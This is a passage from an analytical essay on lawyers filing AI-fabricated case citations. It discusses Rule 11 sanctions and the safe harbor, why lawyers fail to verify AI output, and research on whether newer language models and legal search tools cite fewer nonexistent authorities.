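Gunder's other main doubt concerned Rule 11's safe harbor, which gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing. She drew on the law professor Charles Yablon, who divided lawyers who file baseless papers into tricksters, idealists, gamblers and "slackers". A trickster may want to keep pursuing a bad claim to run up the other side's costs, but a slacker who filed an invented case by mistake gains nothing by defending it and will probably withdraw it at once. Gunder thought this might already have happened dozens of times without public notice. Yablon also doubted that heavier sanctions would have more than a marginal effect on slackers, because their filings were already hurting them.

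Her argument is consistent with the fact that none of Rodriguez's 50 cases began with an opponent's motion. But opponents may also have found it easier to point out the fakes in their next brief and leave any sanctions to the judge.

Rodriguez illustrates the unfairness of the safe harbor with two imaginary lawyers, Hal and Hillary. Hillary spends time finding the fake cases in Hal's brief and notifies him, and he withdraws them. He pays nothing and she cannot recover her costs, so he has little reason to change his habits before the next brief. Rodriguez compares the waiting period to a gag order on Hillary. That seems overstated, since the rule delays only her sanctions motion. As he acknowledges, she can still expose the fakes in her response to the brief, though she then gives up the chance to recover her expenses. The judge can also still issue a show-cause order after Hal withdraws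 the cases.

The safe harbor also helps the other side, because it can remove a false citation from a case within three weeks, far sooner than any sanction in the cases above.

### What happened when Rule 11 was stricter

American courts have already tried to make sanctions more certain. The 1983 amendment to Rule 11 made them compulsory and expressly allowed judges to make the offender pay the other side's fees. This gave lawyers a financial reason to accuse each other, and courts then faced many side disputes about sanctions.

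Sanctions were unpredictable even when they were mandatory. Judges disagreed about which arguments were frivolous, and Gunder quotes Yablon's finding of "widely different sanction rates" across districts and circuits. When the 1993 amendment restored judges' discretion and introduced the safe harbor, Justice Scalia objected that the new rule was "toothless" and that lawyers could file reckless papers knowing they had nothing to lose.

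Sanctions motions did become less common, which Yablon attributed partly to a change in timing. Opponents could no longer bring a motion after the case had ended, so judges were less likely to condemn an argument merely because it had lost. The decline does not show whether lawyers filed more or fewer baseless papers. In a 2005 Federal Judicial Center survey, however, more than 80% of 278 judges said that the rule was needed and was right as it stood.

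The failure of the 1983 rule is only partly relevant to fabricated citations. Judges can usually agree on whether a case exists, so automatic punishment for inventing one should cause fewer disputes than it did for frivolous arguments, and it would not discourage novel arguments. Punishing misstated holdings automatically would bring back the old difficulty, because honest lawyers can disagree about what a decision means.

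### Rodriguez's four proposals

Rodriguez wants to change Rule 11 and its official guidance so that courts find fabricated citations sooner and punish them more reliably. He proposes that the rules committee spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires. Lawyers would have to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and review any AI-written argument for logic and merit. They could not delegate this responsibility to other people or to software. But courts already expect most of this. The Second Circuit held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, and lawyers who don't read the cases may not read the guidance either. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, a piece opposing compulsory labels on AI-assisted filings, argues that judges should simply enforce the existing rule. The malpractice research offers some support for clearer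 standards, though the comparison is loose.

His amendment on bad faith would apply one objective test of reasonableness whether the opponent or the judge started the proceeding. This would reverse the result in *Pennie*. That court's concern about frightening lawyers away from legitimate arguments is a serious objection because his draft covers every kind of Rule 11 violation. An amendment limited to nonexistent authorities would avoid most of this problem. The practical gain might also be small, since only two of the eight Second Circuit rulings in his collection ended without a sanction.

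Rodriguez would also remove the safe harbor for papers that cite "non-existent legal authorities". The accuser would have to swear to the steps taken to look for them. Withdrawing the paper could reduce the penalty but would no longer prevent one. The change would let Hillary recover her costs, but it would give Hal less reason to admit the error promptly. It would save at most three weeks in a process that can take most of a year. Rodriguez says in a note that he means to cover false quotations and other misrepresentations of law, but the draft mentions only authorities that don't exist. A lawyer who put invented words into a real case, as Heather Hersh did 16 times, could argue that the safe harbor still applied.

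Finally, he would let judges award fees in proceedings they start themselves. He would also require a sanction to be "tailored" to what deters, rather than "limited" to it as in the present rule. More than half of the judges in the 2005 survey thought Rule 11 should both deter and compensate. Allowing these awards could bring back the fee disputes of the 1980s, but many judges already award fees, sometimes under other powers. Ten of the 43 cases in which Rodriguez found Rule 11 sanctions included an order for fees or costs, even though the judge had raised the issue. In one Michigan case, the court acknowledged that a penalty should ordinarily go to the court but preferred to give it to the party hurt by the misconduct.

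Of the four proposals, the fee amendment would probably do the most for detection, because it would pay opponents to look for false citations.

### What opponents gain by checking

Opposing lawyers currently have mixed reasons to check each other's citations. Exposing a fake case can destroy the other side's argument and credibility. But checking costs money that the client may never recover, and a lawyer who expects to win anyway may not bother. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or supported an unusual point.

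The association's model rules require lawyers to report a colleague whose misconduct raises a substantial question about honesty or fitness, but a careless error that the colleague withdraws at once may not meet that test. Such errors are also the most likely to stay hidden.

Courts have begun to penalize lawyers who don't check their opponents' citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found the appeal frivolous and fined the lawyer who had filed fabricated citations $10,000. But it refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's show-cause order. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several similar rulings. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's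 citations to nonexistent cases and said judges should not be the last line of defense. It imposed no sanction on him because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

A dispute over a pet dog had a harsher outcome in March 2026. Joan Pablo Torres Campos had sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody, and her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter rejecting the request. His lawyer failed to notice and cited the same cases in a proposed court order, which the trial judge adopted. A California appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on them, but held that Torres had forfeited the objection because his lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

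Wilkinson calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own papers are accurate. His concern is stronger for fines than for refusing to award fees, which only denies a lawyer a benefit. It is weaker in the dog case, where Torres's lawyer put the fake cases into a document of her own.

These rulings give opponents a reason to check citations, but they can also reduce what the original offender loses. The lawyer in *Noland* avoided a fee award because the other side had been careless too, and Munoz escaped a challenge based on fake cases that her own lawyer had introduced. In a case like *Noland*, a court could preserve both sides' incentive to check by refusing the opponent's fees and adding a similar amount to the offender's fine.

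## Why lawyers file AI output without checking it

The lawyer who files a false citation can catch it before opponents see it, but in most of the cases described so far nobody on that lawyer's side had opened the source. One explanation is that these lawyers didn't realize they were taking a risk. Some didn't know that AI makes up citations, and others assumed that a colleague, an assistant or a research service had already checked them. Because such lawyers never decide to risk a particular false citation, a penalty can influence them only by changing how they routinely work and supervise others.

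### What the lawyers said

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases on Charlotin's list in which a lawyer gave a formal explanation or apology. The lawyers blamed deadlines, illness, bereavement, malware and a lost internet connection, but most often their assistants. At least seven said someone else had drafted the filing or supplied the citations. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief handed the drafting to a paralegal. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer's "professionalism and prior performance". A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone said his law clerk had used AI without his knowledge.

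These explanations are weak evidence of what happened. They were given to judges who were deciding whether to punish the lawyers, and courts usually treat carelessness more leniently than bad faith. 404 Media also looked for cases where a lawyer had offered an explanation, so its collection can't show how common each cause is. Legal Tech Monitor's commentary on the collection, *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), compares the lawyers to parents who tell a judge why they haven't paid child support, not realizing that the judge has heard the same explanations before.

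Admissions that make the speaker look worse are more believable. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Matthew Reeves admitted that he knew about his firm's restriction on AI research, so he couldn't plead ignorance. Blaming an assistant is less believable than such an admission but more believable than a complete excuse, because it helps rebut a charge of deliberate deceit without excusing the lawyer.

### Who the offenders are

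In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases that Charlotin had listed by October 9, 2025, and that involved lawyers or paralegals. She looked up the lawyers responsible and counted 129 firms and government offices.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
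| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practiced alone, for instance from a firm name such as "Law Office of Jane Smith". A bigger limitation is that she doesn't say what share of all court papers small practices file. Practices of up to 25 lawyers offend at the same rate as everyone else if they file 90% of those papers, but at six times the rate of everyone else if they file 60%.

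Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared in more than one case. One, a family-court lawyer, had four cases within 30 days. He may have written some of the later filings before the first ruling, so he didn't necessarily ignore a sanction.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

False citations also come from firms with the staff and training to catch them, though the table may suggest otherwise. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms and an adviser to OpenAI, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion it had filed on April 9 for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

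Sullivan & Cromwell had safeguards that a solo practitioner usually lacks. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules on AI, and the firm tracked completion. Its office manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Partner Andrew Dietderich wrote in a letter that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the firm's separate citation review had then missed the errors. The letter listed roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related papers, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). Some of the errors were ordinary human mistakes.

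The apology shows that large firms also fail to check AI output, as earlier cases had. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reports that a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, which has more than 1,000 lawyers, drafted motions in a lawsuit against Walmart in which AI had invented eight of the nine cases cited. According to Landymore's *Judge Gives Humiliating Punishment to Lawyers Caught Using AI in Court*, two lawyers from Cozen O'Connor, another large firm, submitted a document with at least 14 apparently fictitious citations, and one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT.

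Cases from a few large firms cannot show whether small practices fail more often. Opponents with the resources of Boies Schiller may also catch errors that would go unnoticed in a smaller case. But Sullivan & Cromwell's experience suggests that a written policy may not be enough to make lawyers check. The firm had told its lawyers exactly what to do, and at least two safeguards failed on the same document.

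Joe Patrice, the Above the Law editor who wrote about the apology, suspects that lawyers edit less carefully when AI gives them something that already looks finished, though he concedes that he does not know how Sullivan & Cromwell prepared the motion. He also says that AI is making lawyers "dumber", but the evidence for that is mixed. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 law students in which early use of AI did not reduce their later understanding of the legal principles. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the students who had used AI early even did better later without it. But a lawyer who understands the law well may still not look up the cases cited in a draft.

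### Work that passes between lawyers

When several lawyers share a brief, each may think that another has checked it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles, two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial and had little time for a brief about which documents the insurer had to hand over. He gathered material with CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI research tool and turned it into an outline. On April 9, 2025, he emailed the outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them he had used AI.

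The K&L Gates lawyers turned the outline into a draft. One of them, Ryan Keech, swore that he had not doubted the citations because he had worked with Copeland for years and respected him. Keech commented on the draft and left the final version to Copeland's firm. He "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone there would check the citations, and Copeland assumed that someone had. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist, according to the order and sworn statements filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

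K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using any legal AI tool until they had been trained on it, and neither Keech nor his colleague had access. This safeguard did not stop the invented cases, because they reached the two lawyers in an email from a trusted partner at another firm.

The *Lacey* statements are better evidence than most excuses because Wilner, a retired magistrate judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, said he had no reason to doubt them, and Copeland handed over a version of the AI-generated outline. Copeland also admitted that he had already read the State Bar of California's guidance on AI and knew he had to double-check his sources. He knew the danger in general but did not connect it with the notes he was sending.

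Checking failed in a similar way in *Lexos v. Overstock*, where five lawyers on one side each expected another to do it, according to FindLaw. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing papers that contained fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Peter LoDuca had similarly relied on Steven Schwartz in *Mata*. LoDuca told the judge, "It never dawned on me that this was a bogus case," Fortune (2023) reported.

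Adding lawyers to a brief can make it more likely that nobody checks the citations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer working alone checks them 80% of the time, so 20% of briefs go unchecked, but that when five lawyers share the work, each checks only 20% of the time, relying on the other four. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody checks is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Deadlines and fees

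Copeland had a trial scheduled to start the day the *Lacey* brief was due, and both he and Keech described a rush to file it. Other lawyers in 404 Media's collection gave similar accounts. One in South Carolina, who had used Microsoft's Copilot, blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan said they lost their internet connection close to a midnight deadline, while assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits, and missed text that AI had inserted in brackets after several citations. Haste explains why lawyers skipped the check better than it explains why they trusted the text.

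AI appeals to hurried lawyers because it saves time. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or without AI. The students' productivity rose by between 38% and 140% on five of the tasks, according to AI World (2026). If all of that gain were saved time, a ten-hour task would take between four and seven hours. Checking 20 citations at six minutes each would then take two hours, or between a third and three-quarters of the time saved.

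A full check can take much longer than six minutes a citation. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, spent several hours on each of 28 student assignments, checking whether the sources supported the students' claims. He concludes in LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* that for some tasks, using AI and then checking everything may take longer than ordinary legal research. A lawyer who has promised a client savings from AI, or planned a week around the time saved, therefore has a reason not to check thoroughly.

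Fee arrangements can add to the pressure. A Florida lawyer in 404 Media's collection had taken an appeal without charge, so any time he spent checking citations would have been unpaid. He then realized he lacked experience with appeals, paid a freelance paralegal out of his own pocket to help draft the brief, and filed it without looking up the authorities it cited.

Pfefferkorn found that lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 64 cases and lawyers for defendants in 35. Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the damages and earn nothing extra for checking, which might help explain the gap. But she did not record how the lawyers charged, and the gap could also arise if plaintiffs' lawyers are more likely to work in small practices. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Patrice said that AI could push more firms from hourly billing to a price for each piece of work, which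 he thought might increase the temptation to accept an AI system's first draft.

### AI in editing and ordinary software

Harrison Howie, the Oklahoma lawyer who filed eleven faulty papers in *Mattox*, testified that ChatGPT had "changed his citations" when he used it to polish his writing. If so, he wrongly assumed that it would edit only his prose. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT this way may not expect it to change the cases cited, and may see no need to check the citations again.

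The 2025 ruling in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, gives some support to his account. Howie cited "Williams v. Borden" as a 1981 Oklahoma decision at page 731 of volume 637 of the Pacific Reporter, which prints state decisions. A real *Williams v. Borden* begins at the same volume and page of the Federal Reporter, but it is a 1980 federal appeals decision and does not contain the law he quoted. Changing "F.2d" to "P.2d" and adjusting the court and date would turn the real citation into Howie's.

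The court listed twelve invented cases, and for six of them it found a real case with the same or nearly the same name. Most of the others don't look like altered citations. For example, the court found nothing at the reference given for "Creech v. Melton". ChatGPT can also produce a partly real citation when a lawyer asks it for research, so the resemblances don't prove that Howie started with correct citations. He was also less credible because he had first told the court that the errors were clerical.

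Lawyers may also use generative AI without thinking of it as AI. A lawyer in Washington, DC, used the AI product in Lexis for research, then ran the brief through the editing programs ProWritingAid and Grammarly. The lawyer told the court, "I was unaware quotes had been added," but also admitted to ignoring a Lexis warning to double-check citations, so the editing software may not have been to blame.

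A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision without realizing that it included AI-assisted research. She could not produce the search history because the colleague who had supplied the citations was by then suspended from practice. LLRX's *Teaching Legal Research in the Generative AI Era* argues that students who have learned to regard Westlaw and Lexis as the gold standard automatically trust the new AI features in both. Unlike the older search pages, which list cases for the user to open and compare, an AI answer doesn't show which cases it left out.

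It is hard to say how often built-in AI is responsible, because only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. AI built into other software is probably undercounted, because lawyers who don't realize they have used it can't name it.

### Why people trust the output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Fluent writing makes this overreliance easier. The *Lacey* brief included a smooth sentence, attributed to a real California decision, saying that an insurer's claims files are not privileged unless a lawyer wrote or requested them to help give legal advice. The decision contains no such sentence, but the brief misled even Wilner at first.

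In Alimardani's study, students practiced using AI responsibly and checking its output before they wrote their assignments. Few students invented sources, but several misreported the content of real ones. One wrote that self-driving cars could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The figure in the source was for shared robotic taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Alimardani calls this problem "verification drift", in which users start out cautious and then check less as they read one plausible answer after another. He inferred this from the assignments and did not measure how the students' checking changed. Only 28 of the 72 students in the course took part, and the study had no untrained comparison group.

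Lawyers' caution might fade because checking often turns up no errors. If 2% of an AI system's citations are false and the errors are independent, a lawyer who carefully checks the first 50 has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance rises to 78%. A lawyer who finds nothing has reason from experience to think checking is a waste of time, even though the next brief may contain an invented case.

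Larger experiments outside law also find that people often fail to correct a machine's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favorably.

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports an experiment based on drone warfare. Participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. Their first judgments were mostly right. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, they usually changed their minds.

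Warnings about AI errors have been uneven in getting people to check its output. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math, then gave them both kinds of task. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the math. Some said they trusted AI with math anyway, and some said the time limit had made them check less.

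None of these experiments tested practicing lawyers filing real papers, and people may be more careful when their own work is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on AI-assisted decision-making. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in their judgments. The review suggests that much of the bias came from participants with no incentive to look carefully. Lawyers do have an incentive, so the drone experiment probably exaggerates how readily they would defer to a machine.

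### Whether penalties can make lawyers careful

Judges hold that lawyers can be sanctioned for carelessness, and after years of publicity they treat ignorance of AI's faults as negligence in itself. Legal Tech Monitor says that judges might once have given early users the benefit of the doubt, but that time is well past. In *Mattox*, Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson found that Howie had not meant to deceive anyone, but he described recklessness as "the conscious decision to proceed in the absence of knowledge". Howie chose to sign eleven papers without opening the cases cited in them.

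That reasoning fits Howie better than Keech, who expected a check to happen and chose to rely on someone else without asking. A penalty could still influence that choice by making lawyers ask who is checking and where the citations came from.

Courts have tried to encourage this by punishing people other than the one who used AI. Robertson fined Howie $3,000. He fined the lawyer who had referred the case to Howie $2,000 and the managing partner of another firm involved $1,000. He also barred the local counsel, who had joined the case "as a favor" and never read the papers, from sponsoring out-of-state lawyers in that district for a year. In *Lacey*, Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and sanctioned the two firms instead of the individual lawyers. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100, threw out the brief and denied its request for documents.

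Such penalties could have a large effect if they made every lawyer on a team a little less willing to rely on the others. In the earlier example with five lawyers, raising each one's chance of checking from 20% to 40% would cut the chance that nobody checks from 33% to about 8%, even though each would still be far less likely to check than the lawyer who worked alone.

Some lawyers changed their procedures after they got in trouble. The Texas lawyer banned his staff from using AI and required a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. The lawyer who had referred the *Mattox* case adopted a policy of verifying all AI-assisted filings. But these lawyers had good reason to impress a judge, and nobody has published a follow-up on whether they kept the new rules. The printouts seem more promising than a general instruction to be careful, because a supervisor can see at once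 when one is missing.

In experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them after each item whether they had been right. Scientific American reports that both measures reduced reliance on faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. Like the cash reward, a fine gives lawyers a reason to be right, but it is a poor substitute for the feedback because a lawyer may file dozens of unchecked papers before anyone reports an error.

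Knowing about the penalty does not ensure regular checking. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* Of these students, 81.6% said they knew that submitting hallucinated cases could lead to contempt-of-court consequences, yet 52.6% said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Because those percentages add up to more than 100, at least 34% of the students must have given both answers. The students were a convenience sample and were not filing papers in court, where they might have been more careful.

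Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. John and colleagues suggest that a bad experience makes people more careful. Careful checking could also explain the encounters, since students who check more will find more fakes. If John and colleagues are right, a lawyer might learn as much from privately catching an error as from being fined.

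Even a direct warning from a court sometimes fails. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after learning that one of his citations was invented, promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence, as one of the justices pointed out. Ignorance cannot explain that, and it is hard to see it as a calculated risk either.

A penalty can deter lawyers who have not yet been caught only if they hear about it. In *Lacey*, Copeland told Wilner that exposure alone would stop him and his colleagues from repeating the mistake. Wilner agreed, but thought deterring other lawyers required more. A Hawaii lawyer whose $100 sanction made the local news told 404 Media the story had hurt business. The lawyer also said other attorneys there had been sanctioned without attracting attention, and that "unless you know what to search for, you're not going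 to find it anywhere."

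## Whether better AI tools will end the problem

If AI systems stopped inventing cases, lawyers who don't check their citations would do much less harm. Liu and colleagues describe a common belief that this will happen as models improve. On that view, false citations are a temporary problem that courts don't need to deter.

Some evidence supports the view that better AI tools will end the problem. Charlotin credits better models and tools for much of the decline in new cases during 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in areas such as law, medicine and finance. That figure comes from the company's own tests and doesn't show how many errors remain.

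### How a model produces a false citation

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. When the model writes a brief, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats the process.

A language model produces a citation the way it produces other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It has learned from its training text that a citation contains two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year. The full reference for a famous decision such as *Chambers v. NASCO* appears in that text many times, so the correct numbers are by far the most likely to come next. An obscure decision may appear once or not at all, in which case many volume and page numbers are about equally likely, and the model still writes one of them. It does not check the result against a list of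 real cases unless someone has connected it to one.

A model could write that it doesn't know of a suitable case, but its training discourages this. Demir cites Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. In a court filing, a wrong guess is much worse than no answer.

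AI models seem to guess most often about things that are real but obscure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented artworks and research papers, and on real but little-known ones. The models declined to answer more often about the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a few traces of the obscure items in the training data give a guess some chance of being right. A lawyer who needs a decision on an unusual point is asking about this kind of obscure material.

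Follow-up questions can make matters worse, because the model writes each answer from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. So Steven Schwartz learned nothing in *Mata* by asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, because the program produced its answer the same way it had produced the case.

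A search tool sends a query to a legal database and adds the passages it finds to the text that the model is continuing. The model can then copy the correct citation from that text. The software can also link each citation to the decision, which confirms that the case exists. But the search may return the wrong cases, and the model may still misstate what a case decided.

### The Princeton experiment

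Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether newer models make fewer of these errors. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found fake citations, and the models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American decisions.

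A citation counted as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, one citation paired the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with a Federal Reporter reference that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. False quotations and misstated holdings did not count, so the true error rates were probably higher.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance.

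Even when only a small share of citations is false, many briefs can contain at least one. If a share *p* of citations is false and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a 20-citation brief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
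| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% |

The errors probably cluster in certain briefs, because models repeat their mistakes and some legal topics are more obscure than others. Fewer briefs would then contain a false citation than if the errors were independent, but the briefs with at least one would contain more false citations.

It is unclear why the rate rose. GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases in the experiment but had the lowest error rates, so newer models' tendency to cite more obscure cases does not seem to explain the increase.

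Liu and colleagues conclude that the errors "will not self-correct as models improve". Their experiment shows that a newer model can be worse than an older one, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers one company's free models, and OpenAI has since replaced the newest one tested. If the 52.5% reduction that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant applied to GPT-5.1's citations, the error rate would be about 3.1%, and 47% of 20-citation briefs would still contain at least one false citation.

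Fan and colleagues found steadier progress when they asked models legal questions and checked each claim against its cited source. GPT-5 made false or unsupported claims 52.8% of the time, GPT-5.2 46.4%, and GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning 33.5%. These rates are much higher than Princeton's because the questions were deliberately hard and a claim also failed if its cited source was real but did not support it.

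### Models released in 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which put 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions to 33 models and checked whether the statute sections they cited exist. Without a search tool, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, did worst, inventing 53%.

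A model that makes no errors in 6,157 citations could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.05%. If a model did as well on American cases, at most about 1% of 20-citation briefs would contain an invented authority, compared with 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. That would nearly end the problem of invented cases.

However, a wrong guess is more likely to name something real when it is a statute section than when it is a case. Sections are numbered consecutively, so a wrong guess about a well-known law will often name a section that exists, while a wrong guess at a case name, volume and page will almost never match a real decision. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models on American-style case citations, also without search. All scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the right citation, and they usually gave a specific wrong answer. The test dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the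 models that did best on Thai law in November, and there seems to be no similar test of those models on American cases.

Measured error rates also depend on which database researchers check the citations against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, prepared ten weeks apart. The apparent rate of false citations dropped from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% because the earlier version was missing many real cases. Princeton's figures are less open to this problem because its researchers also searched Westlaw.

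Better models help only if people use them. With a search tool, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.74 per question in the Thai test, while the smallest models cost about a tenth of a cent. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour can easily afford the better model, but self-represented litigants may rely on whatever is free. Old or cheap models may keep producing fake cases for years after the best ones have stopped.

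### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases offered a solution as early as 2023. As Rodriguez notes, LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI that October, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In 2024, Stanford researchers tested three such products, Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that the tools made fewer errors than general models such as GPT-4. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Demir. The products have since changed, so these figures are out of date. The percentages refer to answers that contained a hallucination, including answers in which a real source did not support the claim. They are sometimes misread as the share of citations that were fake.

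Later tests suggest that models largely stop inventing authorities when they use search. In the Thai test, the 13 commercial models invented almost no statute sections once they had a search tool. Several small models seldom or never used the tool, and some still invented around a fifth of their citations. No comparable public test of the 2026 versions of the Lexis and Westlaw tools appears to exist.

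Search does less to ensure that the answers are right. Fan and colleagues tested two late-2025 models on legal questions with and without web search. With search, the rate of false or unsupported claims fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but rose slightly for GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The models searched the open web, which lacks some of the decisions in Westlaw and Lexis, so a good legal database might have helped more.

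In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, relying on a reputable tool was no defense to false citations. The federal court in Tacoma was equally strict about ignorance of the technology in *Ledoux v. Outliers* (2026), where a lawyer had filed dozens of inaccurate citations and two expert reports with similar errors. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) concludes that not understanding how the technology works is no excuse. Demir reports that in October 2026 a New York federal court reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

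These rulings follow from Rule 11, which requires the person who signs a filing to make an inquiry, whatever software they used. They also respond to the difficulty of telling which citations came from a reliable source once a document combines citations from different tools. Trent Copeland's outline in *Lacey*, for example, combined material from two legal products and Google's Gemini.

A trusted brand can also make supervisors less careful. The New York State Bar Association describes a dispute over an alleged house collapse in which a junior lawyer apparently used AI to research and write a brief, did not verify it, and falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw.

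### Why fewer errors can mean less checking

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the changes in GPT-5.5 Instant, including its greater accuracy, could lead people to rely on it more. If lawyers check fewer citations as a result, that could cancel some of the benefit of greater accuracy. For example, if a tool's error rate fell from 6% to 2% but the share of citations that lawyers left unchecked rose from 20% to 70%, the number of false citations reaching court would rise from 12 to 14 per 1,000 citations.

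Lawyers who already leave 20% of citations unchecked can increase that share at most fivefold, so a tool that cuts errors by more than that will reduce the number filed even if everyone stops checking. The best new models may have passed that point for invented cases.

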